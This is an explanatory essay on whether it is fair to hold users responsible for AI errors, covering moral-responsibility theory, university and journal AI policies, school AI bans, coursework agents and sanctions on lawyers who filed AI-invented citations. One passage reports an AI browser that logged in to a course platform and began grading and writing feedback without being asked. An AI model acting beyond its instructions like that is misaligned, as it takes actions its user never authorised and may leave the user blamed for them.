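# When holding the user responsible for AI stops making sense

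## What does it mean to hold the user responsible for an AI?

Schools, hospitals, law firms and companies that let people work with artificial intelligence (AI) usually make the user responsible for the result. Harvard's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* contain a typical version of this user-responsibility rule, placed right after a warning that AI-generated material can be inaccurate, misleading or entirely invented: "You are responsible for any content that you publish that includes AI-generated material." In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar rule among nine that recur in the policies of 101 American universities.

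The rule rests on what philosophers call the instrumental view, which holds that an AI system is a tool, so responsibility for its effects always lies with people. For example, an accountant who uses a calculator is still responsible for filing a wrong tax return. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends this view against the writer Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought and intention and reflect on their own conduct, and that current machines do none of this. Margaryan adds that AI should remain firmly under human control. This is a claim about what people should do, and a particular user may or may not have that control at a given time.

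Most scholars accept at least one part of this view, that the AI itself cannot be held responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and denies that they are moral agents, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 366 papers on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) in higher education. About 40 percent of the papers framed AI mainly as a tool, and no sentence in the titles or abstracts made an AI responsible for anything. Yet the papers that framed AI as a tool also had the highest rate of phrases in which the AI acts (creates, supports, changes, produces), so calling AI a tool settles little about how much it does by itself.

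The instrumental view also does not single out the user. It places responsibility with people, who can include a tool's makers and owners as well as its user. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, compares AI to trained dogs. A dog can pursue a goal but cannot bear moral responsibility, and Köhler thinks the same of current AI. Whoever trains and sells a police dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure the handler can control it, and warn of the risks. The handler must keep it from harming bystanders and must not use it for work it was never trained to do. Either can be at fault when the dog bites someone it shouldn't. Köhler holds AI designers to stricter norms than dog breeders because designers have more control over what they make.

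### Who else could answer

Suppose a company trains a system to mark possible tumours on chest scans. A hospital buys it, and a radiologist reads the marked scans and signs the reports. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts it into service. The radiologist is the user, the person who gives the system its task or acts on its output. (In other settings the user may be a student or a consumer, and a company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both developer and deployer.) Suppose the system then fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too. The company chose the training scans and decided how sensitive the system should be, the hospital decided which patients' scans go through it and how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift, and the radiologist signed the report.

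In its weak form, the user-responsibility rule means that the radiologist answers alongside whoever else contributed. In its strong form, only the radiologist answers. Most guidance doesn't make clear which form is meant. Harvard's sentence fits both, though the rest of the page leans towards the weak form, since the university's own security office must assess vendors' AI tools for risk before anyone uses them and so takes on part of the work. UBC Okanagan's *Graduate Education and Generative AI* uses stronger wording. It makes students "solely responsible" for ensuring that their use of AI and their work comply with university policy, but that covers much less than every harm an AI system might cause. The University of Westminster tells students that they remain "fully responsible" for what they submit, which still allows others to be fully responsible too, as when two people push a car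 into a river together.

Readers who see no other party named will probably assume the strong form is meant, and developers are the party most often left out. The abstracts that Poudyal studied mention AI 2,050 times, students 1,385 times, and developers and vendors 25 times. Of 166 statements about who must do something, two concerned developers and 33 named nobody in particular. Only six concerned students, compared with dozens for institutions and teachers. Poudyal used simple counting rules and looked only at titles and abstracts, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

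### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A slightly different division works better for reading guidance addressed to users: having a duty to check, having to explain, deserving blame, and being liable. This list omits causing an outcome because that is a precondition of blame and seldom what an institution is asking for.

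A duty to check concerns what the user should do, so a user can neglect it even if no harm follows. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, gives users the responsibility to "verify content". Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a badly set duty is requiring a driver to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle, which people cannot do.

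Having to explain means that others can fairly ask the user what happened and why. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version, "strict moral answerability", which holds whether or not the person was at fault. Its running example is the head of a research group whose AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If the agent sent a confidential file to a journalist, she would owe the people affected an explanation, because she had the chance to set limits beforehand. Her explanation might show that she had set sensible ones.

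Deserving blame goes further, since it makes resentment, reproach or punishment fitting. Causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it. Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame.

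In the hospital case, the four kinds of responsibility can be separated. The radiologist has a duty to check each scan and owes the patient an account of what went wrong. If the tumour was too faint for any careful reader to see, the radiologist deserves no blame, but the hospital may still have to pay. Institutional guidance tends not to distinguish these kinds of responsibility. The University of Westminster asks students to verify facts and references, and then to "be able to explain and take full responsibility" for what they submit. Besides the duties to check and explain, "full responsibility" could mean blame, a penalty or both. Students can follow these rules easily enough while all goes well. The trouble starts after an error, when an institution treats a rule that students accepted as a duty to check as grounds for punishment, which needs more justification.

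### Three conditions for blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, knew or could have known the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. For people working with AI, it makes sense to widen the third condition from freedom to act otherwise to a fair opportunity to do so.

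Control means that the person could have changed what happened. In computing, many people often share control, and each has only a little. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom later died. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. People also tend to have less control as a system takes more steps without anyone's approval.

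Knowledge means that the person knew what was happening or was able to find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes philosophers' disagreement over whether blame requires actual awareness or only the capacity for it. For workplace and classroom rules, the capacity has to be enough, or a user could escape blame by never looking. But the user must really have been able to find out. One of the Therac-25's operators had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she missed the one that mattered. Some American judges have relied on scores for the risk of reoffending without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret.

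Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that blame and punishment presuppose a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Fair opportunity is the central idea in their account, and it includes both a person's mental capacities and their situation. The control and knowledge conditions already cover part of this, so the third condition, fair opportunity, mainly concerns the situation: time, training, access to the evidence, and permission to say no. A radiologist may have the power to overrule the system and access to the full scan, but also a quota that leaves twenty seconds per patient. That radiologist has control and could in principle have the knowledge, but lacks a fair opportunity.

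Some philosophers, known as attributionists, reject these conditions. They hold that people are blameworthy whenever their conduct reflects their own judgements or attitudes, even if they lacked control. This disagreement matters less for AI than one might expect. An attributionist can blame a student who hands in invented references without checking them, because the omission shows how little the student cares about accuracy. The student is also blameworthy on the standard account. An attributionist would find no bad attitude to blame in a nurse who checked an AI's output as carefully as the shift allowed.

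People's own sense of responsibility follows these conditions only roughly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose from a list of six remedies, of which a support system left six, four, two or one available. Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two felt as responsible as those with six. This fits the idea that responsibility needs a real choice, but in the final round every remedy led to a crash. Participants with several options answered the questions about responsibility just after a failure that nothing on the list could have prevented, although some had also made avoidable mistakes in earlier rounds. A user's readiness to accept blame is therefore weak evidence that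 the blame is fair. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which make the human overseer look responsible without providing the means to prevent harm.

### When guidance is incoherent

An institution's guidance is incoherent when the institution blames the user for an outcome while removing or denying any of the three conditions (the user's control, knowledge or fair opportunity). This is a working definition for judging guidance, not a settled one in philosophy or law.

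Probably the most common example is a manager who tells staff to use AI to save time and also to check every line. Suppose a report takes three hours to write by hand. The AI drafts it in ten minutes, but checking the draft properly takes nearly three hours, so staff can't both save time and check every line. A manager who sets deadlines as though the time were saved, then reprimands someone for letting an error through, is blaming a person who had no fair chance to catch it. If a proper check took only twenty minutes, staff could follow both instructions, and the manager could fairly reprimand anyone who skipped the check. People may also lack the knowledge to check. Poudyal notes that teachers may tell learners to verify AI answers when the learners have neither the sources nor the background to do so.

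Requiring users to do a check that nobody could do is bad guidance, but under this definition it is incoherent only if users are also blamed for not doing it. The strong form of the rule isn't always incoherent either. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym and picks the wrong one had everything they needed to avoid the mistake.

Users may also have had their opportunity earlier, when they decided to use the system. Köhler argues that AI's unpredictability makes such users more to blame rather than excusing them, because anyone who sends an armed robot into combat knowing that its behaviour is impossible to predict is reckless. This argument applies well to a student who was free to write the essay unaided, but much less to an employee whose employer requires the system and sets the pace of work. The test therefore includes whether the user could have refused to use the system.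 Philosophers dispute whether there can be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is fairly to blame because neither the user nor anyone else meets the conditions.

### Liability without blame

Courts can hold someone liable on less than this. Negligence, the most common ground for a claim over accidental harm in English-speaking legal systems, is still close to blame, because it means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm. The injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm. A radiologist who signed reports without opening the scans would be a clear case of negligence.

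Strict liability is liability for harm even when the person or company took reasonable care. Many legal systems apply it to makers of defective products, so a patient might recover money from a developer without proving that anyone there was careless. Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did, usually an employer's liability for an employee's wrongful act. The hospital could owe compensation for the radiologist's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

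A rule that does not justify blame can therefore still work for assigning costs. A legislature might make one party pay because that party can buy insurance, or because injured people need someone they can find and sue. But those reasons must apply to the particular party, and they do not obviously apply to the user. In both examples above, an organisation bears the cost regardless of fault. Porter and colleagues describe the opposite danger in medicine, where a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may bear all the liability because the nearest human operator is often the easiest to sue.

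The penalties that universities and employers impose usually carry blame as well as a loss. A student who fails a course over an invented reference loses the credit and also gets a record of misconduct. To defend such a penalty, an institution has to show that the student could have caught the error. It cannot rely on the argument for strict liability, because that argument does not address what anyone deserves.

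## What do schools, universities and journals ask of people who use AI?

Of 101 leading American universities, 98 hold students accountable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content, according to Mehreen and colleagues, who collected 694 of the universities' policy and guidance documents. The only more common rule, found at all 101, is to check with the instructor before using AI. Ninety-six universities ask students to disclose AI use, and 77 call it academic dishonesty to pass off AI content as one's own.

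A university counts as having a rule if one passage in one of its documents states it, and the median university had six documents. So the figure of 98 shows that students at nearly every university could find the rule somewhere, not that they had read it. AI agents did most of the coding, using 432 passages that researchers had labelled by hand. One researcher checked 342 of the agents' labels and confirmed 331, but nobody checked how many passages the agents had missed.

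A study from Madrid seems to contradict this result. In *Beyond Detection*, Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) coded 91 university policies for 12 themes and found only three policies that dealt with checking accuracy. The policies came from a list that Western University maintains, with 75 from the United States and 16 from eight other countries. Díaz and colleagues coded each policy separately, while Mehreen and colleagues pooled everything a university had published. Pooling probably explains much of the difference, because similar gaps appear on other topics. For example, Mehreen and colleagues found rules about confidential data at 92 of 101 universities, while Díaz and colleagues found them in 13 of 91 policies.

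The gap on accuracy is even wider, and the different definitions probably account for the rest. A sentence that holds students accountable for false content meets the American definition even without telling them to check for it, whereas the Madrid team looked for verification itself. Both results can be right if universities usually state who is responsible for errors but seldom explain, in their main policy, how to find them.

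### How the wording affects students

Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, each of whom picked three or four of the nine rules to discuss. Rules that treat AI use as misconduct led some students to hide it. One student admitted pretending to write everything alone, and expected instructors to think students who disclosed AI use were lazy and give them lower marks. Another avoided asking for permission, fearing that the instructor would say no while everyone else kept using AI.

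Students reacted more calmly to the rule about accountability for AI output. They largely accepted it, and several said they already checked what the AI gave them. Instructors disagreed about how far the rule goes. One grades whatever a student hands in, whether or not AI caused the errors. Another agreed that students are accountable but thought instructors must first show them what misuse looks like.

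Mehreen and colleagues conclude that accountability wording can encourage openness and accusatory wording can encourage hiding, though their evidence for the hiding is more direct. The clearest example of openness was a student whose instructor had encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, so the instructor's attitude may have mattered more than the wording. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that gave similar students different wordings. Even so, the interviews give universities a reason to keep the duty to check separate from threats of punishment, since a student who is hiding AI use can't easily ask an instructor for help checking it.

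### Can a first-year student do what the rules ask?

In December 2025, Ireland's Higher Education Authority, the state body that oversees the country's universities and colleges, published a fuller list of students' duties in *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025). Some of these duties are much easier than others for, say, a first-year student writing an essay two months into a degree.

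Honesty about AI use is the easiest requirement to meet. Where the rules say so, students must disclose their use of AI and must not present AI content as their own. A first-year student knows whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph, but may not know that generative AI also produced a search summary or a suggested slide layout. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that many ordinary programs now include generative AI.

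Students also keep "full responsibility" for everything they submit. A first-year student can check that each reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Noticing a subtly wrong claim in a subject they have just begun is much harder, and people with far more experience miss AI errors too. But the student can leave out anything they can't confirm. If "full responsibility" means vouching for what one hands in, a first-year student can manage it, though the essay may be shorter or plainer.

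People need their institution's help to meet the duty to develop their own AI literacy, so O'Sullivan and colleagues require institutions to provide guidance and training. Díaz and colleagues observe that universities have mostly prioritised training staff, so some students may have little training to attend. Students also take part in governance through feedback, committees and pilot schemes. Anyone can give feedback, and the list sets no penalty for not doing so.

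The hardest duty is knowing which rules apply. Students must read each assessment brief, ask when something is unclear and follow each teacher's requirements. Claims of misunderstanding "will not normally excuse non-compliance" if the institution has made guidance available. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) shows how difficult this can be. Poudyal applied the public rules of 20 Australian universities to 15 invented cases, such as a student who lets AI rewrite sentences and discloses it. Of the 300 combinations, 120 were clearly prohibited, 97 were possible breaches and 27 were permitted with conditions. The documents supported no clear answer for the other 56, and none of the 300 met Poudyal's strict standard for "clearly permitted". A second person independently coded 75 of the combinations and agreed with the original verdict on only 57 percent of them.

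If two people who study the documents closely disagree that often, a student's honest misreading is poor evidence of carelessness. Poudyal's cases mostly lacked the assignment's own instructions, which a real student would have. In the one case where those instructions included an explicit ban, the rules of all 20 universities led to the same answer. Refusing to excuse misunderstandings is therefore fair when the instructions are explicit, and much less fair when they only refer to general policy. Asking the teacher helps, but one instructor told Mehreen and colleagues that approving each use is impractical in a class of 200.

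### The charge of "responsible realism"

Some critics object to the whole approach, even where students can comply. In *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism* (2026), Guersenzvaig and Monett examined about forty documents on AI from mostly European universities. They found a stance they call "responsible realism", in which the institution acknowledges that commercial AI does harm, promotes it anyway, and leaves individual users to limit the harm through "responsible use". In a later version, *When Responsibility Enables Ethics Washing* (2026), they argue that this arrangement leaves out technology companies' accountability and shields the institution, which can claim to have acted responsibly because it recommended responsible use. Guersenzvaig and Monett want universities to consider seriously whether to adopt these products at all.

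Guersenzvaig and Monett chose passages to illustrate the pattern, so their work doesn't show how common it is. But a university's decision to supply AI can do harm that careful checking by students would not prevent. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large public university in the United States. Among sections of the same course, access to a built-in AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to roughly the 36th percentile. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. Telling students to use the tutor responsibly would put the burden on the wrong party, because the university decides whether to offer the tutor and can measure its effects.

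Universities have a good reason, though, to hold students responsible for essays and similar coursework. Dabis and Csáki (2024), in *AI and ethics*, studied the first AI policies of 30 leading universities in 2023 and found that their central demand was for assignments to reflect knowledge the student has acquired. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of a war so that the student will learn about them and show that learning. A student who can't vouch for the essay's claims hasn't done that, even if every claim is true. Vouching for the essay is part of the exercise, so a university that requires it isn't making the student take on a software company's responsibility.

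This reply covers accuracy and understanding, but not what a company does with students' data or biases in a model that a student would need hundreds of outputs to notice. Yet the rule at 98 American universities groups inaccurate, biased and unethical content together. The critics have a stronger case about biased and unethical content, particularly when the university chose and promoted the product.

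### Why journals don't accept AI as an author

Research journals apply the user-responsibility rule to people who are better placed to follow it. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work and, as they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, including any part a tool produced, and "liable" for breaches of publication ethics. In practice, such liability usually means a correction or retraction, and seldom a claim for damages.

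The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, gives the same reason for excluding AI. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. They should review and edit what it produced, be able to assert that the text and images contain no plagiarism, and give full citations for quoted material. They may not cite AI output as a primary source, and failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its guidance in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the network's view that authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether people or AI produced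 it.

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy disputes the reason for keeping AI off the list of authors. He accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but argues that the sciences do not require this of human authors either. For instance, a statistician on a paper with forty authors may be unable to defend the laboratory work. Levy sees three options: drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship, keep it and substantially revise current practice, or require each author to answer only for their own contribution. The last option seems closest to how large research teams already work. It would still exclude an AI that can't answer for anything, and would make it fairer to blame the author who used the AI than co-authors who never knew about it.

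The ICMJE moves directly from the claim that AI can't be responsible to the conclusion that humans are. That alone doesn't single out the author, but researchers usually know the field, choose whether to use AI, and can hold back a paper until they have checked it. Courts similarly expect lawyers to check AI-generated citations before filing them. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells editors and reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that may not keep them confidential, unless the authors explicitly agree. AI developers have no duties under these rules, perhaps because a journal can reject a paper but has no authority over an AI company.

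Researchers seem to hide AI use for some of the same reasons as students. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that disclosure rates are very low and that some authors fear biased reviews.

### When the student is a child

Children are less able than researchers to judge an AI system's output, and unlike researchers, they have to attend school and don't choose its software. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts decided to restrict AI instead of relying on pupils to use it well. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14), which affects nearly 600,000 children (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using it on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts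 Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

New York's draft policy in March would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers, but the city dropped it after a backlash. Under the new policy, the city itself will review every technology product used in its schools, including whether vendors meet standards for safety and transparency. It will also switch off the AI in more than 38 programs it had previously allowed. Up to 50,000 high-school students can use five vetted tools under the direct supervision of a trained teacher. There are exceptions for some pupils with disabilities, pupils who are learning English and career programmes.

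City officials defended the policy mainly on grounds of learning, safety and privacy, and didn't discuss who should take the blame for AI errors, but their argument about maturity applies to blame as well. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use safely and a 16-year-old can learn to use. If a 6-year-old gets burned in a school kitchen, people ask where the adults were, but a 16-year-old who has had lessons can bear part of the responsibility. New York will require high-school students to take two 45-minute modules on AI each year. That is little preparation for judging a system's output, so schools will have to rely mainly on supervision.

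A ban can leave children with a duty they can hardly perform. Google Search shows AI summaries by default, and Klein reports that the Los Angeles school district told students not to interact with them. A child who searches for the date of a battle will probably have read the summary before remembering the instruction. Blaming the child would make little sense when the district could look for a search tool without summaries.

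### When an agent does the coursework

Agents change what universities can expect the rule to achieve. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a report on Einstein, an agent designed to log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, describes American students who give entire online courses to agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games. Teachers can't easily avoid this problem by building AI into an assignment. Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that a student told to talk with a chatbot and reflect on the conversation could send an agent to do both.

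A student who deliberately has an AI agent do their work is plainly to blame. The student controls whether the agent starts, knows what it is for, and could have done the work themselves. But a duty to check AI output doesn't address the problem, because even if all the agent's answers are correct, the student has learned nothing and can't vouch for them.

Responsibility is less clear if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* mentions a case in which an AI browser reportedly logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. If a student asked an agent to list deadlines and then found that it had also taken a quiz, the student would not have cheated on purpose. But the university might see only a completed quiz, just as it might if the student had told the agent to take it.

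Universities also struggle to tell whether an agent did the work. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors. Díaz and colleagues note that detectors often accuse innocent students and disproportionately flag non-native English speakers. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI can complete almost all written assignments for undergraduates, according to Spitalniak's *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (2026). The committee wants teachers to be able to update courses without year-long reviews.

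Students can't make that change themselves, however honest they are. Díaz and colleagues report that their university in Madrid is moving towards projects, portfolios and oral defences. An oral defence suits the user-responsibility rule because students must explain what they submitted. It also takes staff time, and exams that require attendance would exclude some of the people online courses exist to serve. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns of the effects on working adults and students with disabilities, and states that no institution can solve the problem alone. Its coordinated response begins with talks with Instructure, which makes Canvas.

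## Why do courts hold lawyers responsible for AI errors?

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, a duty much older than generative AI. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats a signature as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. Judges and opponents rely on that promise because they can't research every point themselves. English lawyers have a similar duty not to mislead the court, and solicitors there remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

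The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most states have adopted in some form, applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Competence requires lawyers to understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, and to check its output as closely as the tool and the task demand. Candour requires them to review citations and legal analysis before filing, and to correct false statements they have already made to a court. Supervision requires managers to set clear policies on AI and see that staff follow them. A lawyer who bills by the hour may not charge for the hours a tool saved, but may charge for time spent instructing it and reviewing its draft, so checking is part of the work that clients pay for.

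### From a prompt to a penalty

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first well-known case of AI-invented citations. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight, and in January 2023 Avianca asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find cases against dismissal, and it made several up. According to Judge Castel's opinion, Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases. Schwartz couldn't find the full text of one case but cited it anyway because he assumed that ChatGPT could not invent a case.

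In March, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. The two lawyers began to admit the truth only in late May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty and held their firm jointly responsible. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April. The penalty was partly for concealment, so Mata is a weaker precedent for punishing a lawyer who trusted a tool and admitted the error at once.

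England's High Court dealt with misplaced trust more directly in June 2025, when Sharp gave its judgment on two cases together in *R (on the application of Frederick Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). One was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank by Hamad Al-Haroun, a businessman. His solicitor had relied on legal research that Al-Haroun had done with AI tools and other online sources. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision bore the name of the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, and Al-Haroun took the blame. She still held the solicitor responsible for the accuracy of what he filed and referred him to his regulator.

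In the other case, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. She denied using AI for her research. Sharp thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The court nevertheless brought no contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

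Sharp treated checking AI research as the same duty as checking a trainee's work. A lawyer who submits false material is in contempt only if they know it is false or have no honest belief that it is true. Carelessness is not enough for contempt, but a careless lawyer may have to pay the other side's wasted costs and will probably be referred to the regulator.

### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

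American penalties were small at first. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found that fines on individual lawyers under Rule 11 had ranged from $250 to $7,500. Some sanctions in 2026 were far heavier. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case also hurts the client, who may not have known how the lawyer did the research. In Ontario, a lawyer has to pay the provincial law society 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs, which an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state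 bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations (AI inventions) in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

The number of known cases involving AI errors in court filings has kept rising. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database that listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally counts a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and includes cases involving people who represented themselves, not just lawyers.

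The same database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). That is about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025, and the rate has since risen to about five a day. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024.

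Sanctions haven't stopped the problem, but they may still have some effect that these figures can't measure. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54 percent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Nobody knows how many filings they prepare with it, so the share of those filings that contain invented cases could be falling even as their number rises.

Rodriguez concludes that current sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. Rule 11 normally lets a lawyer avoid sanctions requested by an opponent by withdrawing the filing within 21 days. Rodriguez would end that protection for hallucinations, define a reasonable inquiry into AI output, and give judges more freedom to make offenders compensate the other side. The clearer standard may matter more than heavier penalties, because a fine deters only people who see the risk. Schwartz, for example, never imagined that ChatGPT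 could make up a case. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls that in 2023 he expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he now calls naive. Florida has taken a more practical step by amending its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

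Blaming a lawyer for an AI error can be fair even if the punishment doesn't deter other lawyers, because fairness depends on whether that lawyer could have avoided the error.

### Why blame is usually fair here

The strongest argument for holding lawyers responsible is that checking a citation takes little time. Suppose a filing cites 30 cases and would take 20 hours to write without AI. At five minutes each, looking up every case takes two and a half hours, so a lawyer who drafts with AI can check them all and still save most of the 20 hours.

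The lawyer can easily find out whether a case exists. Schwartz admitted knowing of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. The pupil barrister may have lacked textbooks and paid databases, but Sharp thought this mitigated her conduct only marginally, if at all, since she could have searched the National Archives' website or walked to her Inn's library. The lawyer also has control, because in all these cases nothing reached the judge until a lawyer filed it. And lawyers usually have a fair opportunity to check, since they have the training, can charge for the time, and can ask for more time. Mata's lawyers had already obtained an extra month to answer Avianca.

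A lawyer must check that a case exists, that any quotation from it is accurate, and that it supports the point. The last two checks take longer, but a lawyer would have to do them for a case found in a textbook too. In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026), an English appeal, all the cited cases seemed to exist, but some had the wrong citation and none was on point. A paralegal had used electronic research tools to summarise the law, and the supervising solicitor read the summaries without verifying them. One summary included the remark "your client was a litigant in person", which was plainly advice to a lawyer and did not belong in a court bundle. Grimshaw held that "even the most simple of checks" would have exposed the errors.

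Lawyers still need to check AI output when they use a specialist product. UNC Law Library cites work by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer tools are probably better, but even a low error rate matters when a filing cites 30 cases.

### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves control what they file just as lawyers do, but they often know much less. Sharp describes a woman who cited nine invented tribunal decisions in her appeal against a tax penalty, which she said had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She hadn't heard of the free websites that publish such decisions, and asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine.

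Almost anyone can look up a citation once told where, so courts could fairly expect people to do so if court forms and letters included the link. Judging whether a real case supports an argument is far harder without training. At least one English decision makes roughly this distinction. According to the law firm Keystone Law, a ruling on trade mark appeals held that fabricated citations may lead to punishment, but honest misunderstandings of what a case stands for should not.

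### Juniors, partners and firms

The person who uses the tool may have less power than the person who signs. In the London housing case, a paralegal passed messages between the barrister and the council on her supervisor's instructions, and Sharp found her not at fault in any way. Grimshaw referred two solicitors to their regulator, but not the paralegal who had used the research tools. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

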